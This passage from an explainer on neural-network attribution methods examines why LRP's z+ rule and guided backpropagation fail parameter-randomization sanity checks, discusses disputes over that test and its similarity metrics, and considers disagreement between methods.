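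Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (*When Explanations Lie*, 2020) applied this test to methods that modify backpropagation, using 200 images for each of three networks. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules, including z⁺ and the common αβ rule with α = 2, produced almost the same heatmaps after the later layers were randomized. DeepLIFT was the only one of these methods to pass. The basic LRP rule's heatmaps also changed, but Sixt and colleagues class it as a gradient method because it matches gradient × input on ReLU networks.

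Their explanation for z⁺ is that it only ever passes on positive shares of relevance. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second sends 40% and 60%. The table follows two opposite starting points through several layers with the same shares:

| Layers passed | All relevance starts in the first neuron | All relevance starts in the second neuron |
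|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

Each layer reduces the difference to 30% of what it was, so after enough layers, where the relevance started has almost no effect on where it ends up. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layer can then change the overall scale of the heatmap but not its pattern.

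Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each neuron sends 200% to one neuron below and −100% to the other, the difference triples at every layer. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues switched off this interaction, its heatmaps converged too.

The last layer determines which class the network predicts, so a method that ignores it can't distinguish between classes. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed this because images in the standard datasets usually contain only one kind of object.

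Many people use the basic rule in the fully connected layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional ones, but this helped only partly. On VGG-16, the later layers could change the brightness of whole areas of the map, but not the details within them.

DeepLIFT passes this test but fails implementation invariance. The opposite is also possible:

| Method | Implementation invariance | Heatmap reacts to random parameters |
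|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | No | Yes |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | No | Barely |
| Each pixel's value as its attribution | Yes | No |

The last method doesn't use the network at all, so it always gives equivalent networks the same map. Implementation invariance limits what an attribution may depend on, while the randomization test checks whether it depends on the parameters at all, so passing one is no evidence of passing the other. Passing both doesn't guarantee correct explanations, since integrated gradients passes both and the impossibility theorem still applies to it.

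### Disputes about the randomization test

A map of fresh random noise would do very well on the randomization test because it changes every time. The test can also be too strict. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that neurons with large activations in the early layers tend to stay influential when someone randomizes only the layers above them. A good method should then produce somewhat similar heatmaps before and after the randomization. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats this warning about its own scores, which can also depend on a convention. On a fully randomized ResNet-50, LIME and KernelSHAP gave every part of the image the same value, and the paper counts a constant map as having zero similarity to the original.

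The result of a randomization test also depends on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized an image classifier and compared the heatmaps from before and after. The model's built-in explanation looks like a clear failure by cosine similarity, which was 0.963, but the overlap between the top 10% of image patches was only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is often high for smooth maps without negative values. The maps (10, 11) and (11, 10), for example, rank their two pixels in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.995. Integrated gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628, but this score isn't directly comparable because its maps can have negative values.

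Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and cites its published shortcomings, which seems right. Sixt and colleagues have stronger evidence than a low score on this test alone, because they also identified the mechanism and confirmed it by feeding random relevance directly into the layers.

### When methods disagree

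The low correlations between methods that Krishna and colleagues measured don't show how many of the explanations were wrong, because a correlation coefficient doesn't distinguish errors from other differences. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can give different attributions for a minimum function because they divide credit differently, and two runs of the same method can differ because they use different baselines. But if DeepLIFT gives nonzero attributions for a network that always outputs zero, those attributions are wrong.

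Disagreement also gives developers a choice of explanations. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that someone can develop a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. Asking for an explanation from a second method might expose this, but agreement between the two wouldn't prove that the explanation answers the user's question. For the three one-feature models at the start of this section, all complete methods agree, and none shows whether raising x would raise the output.
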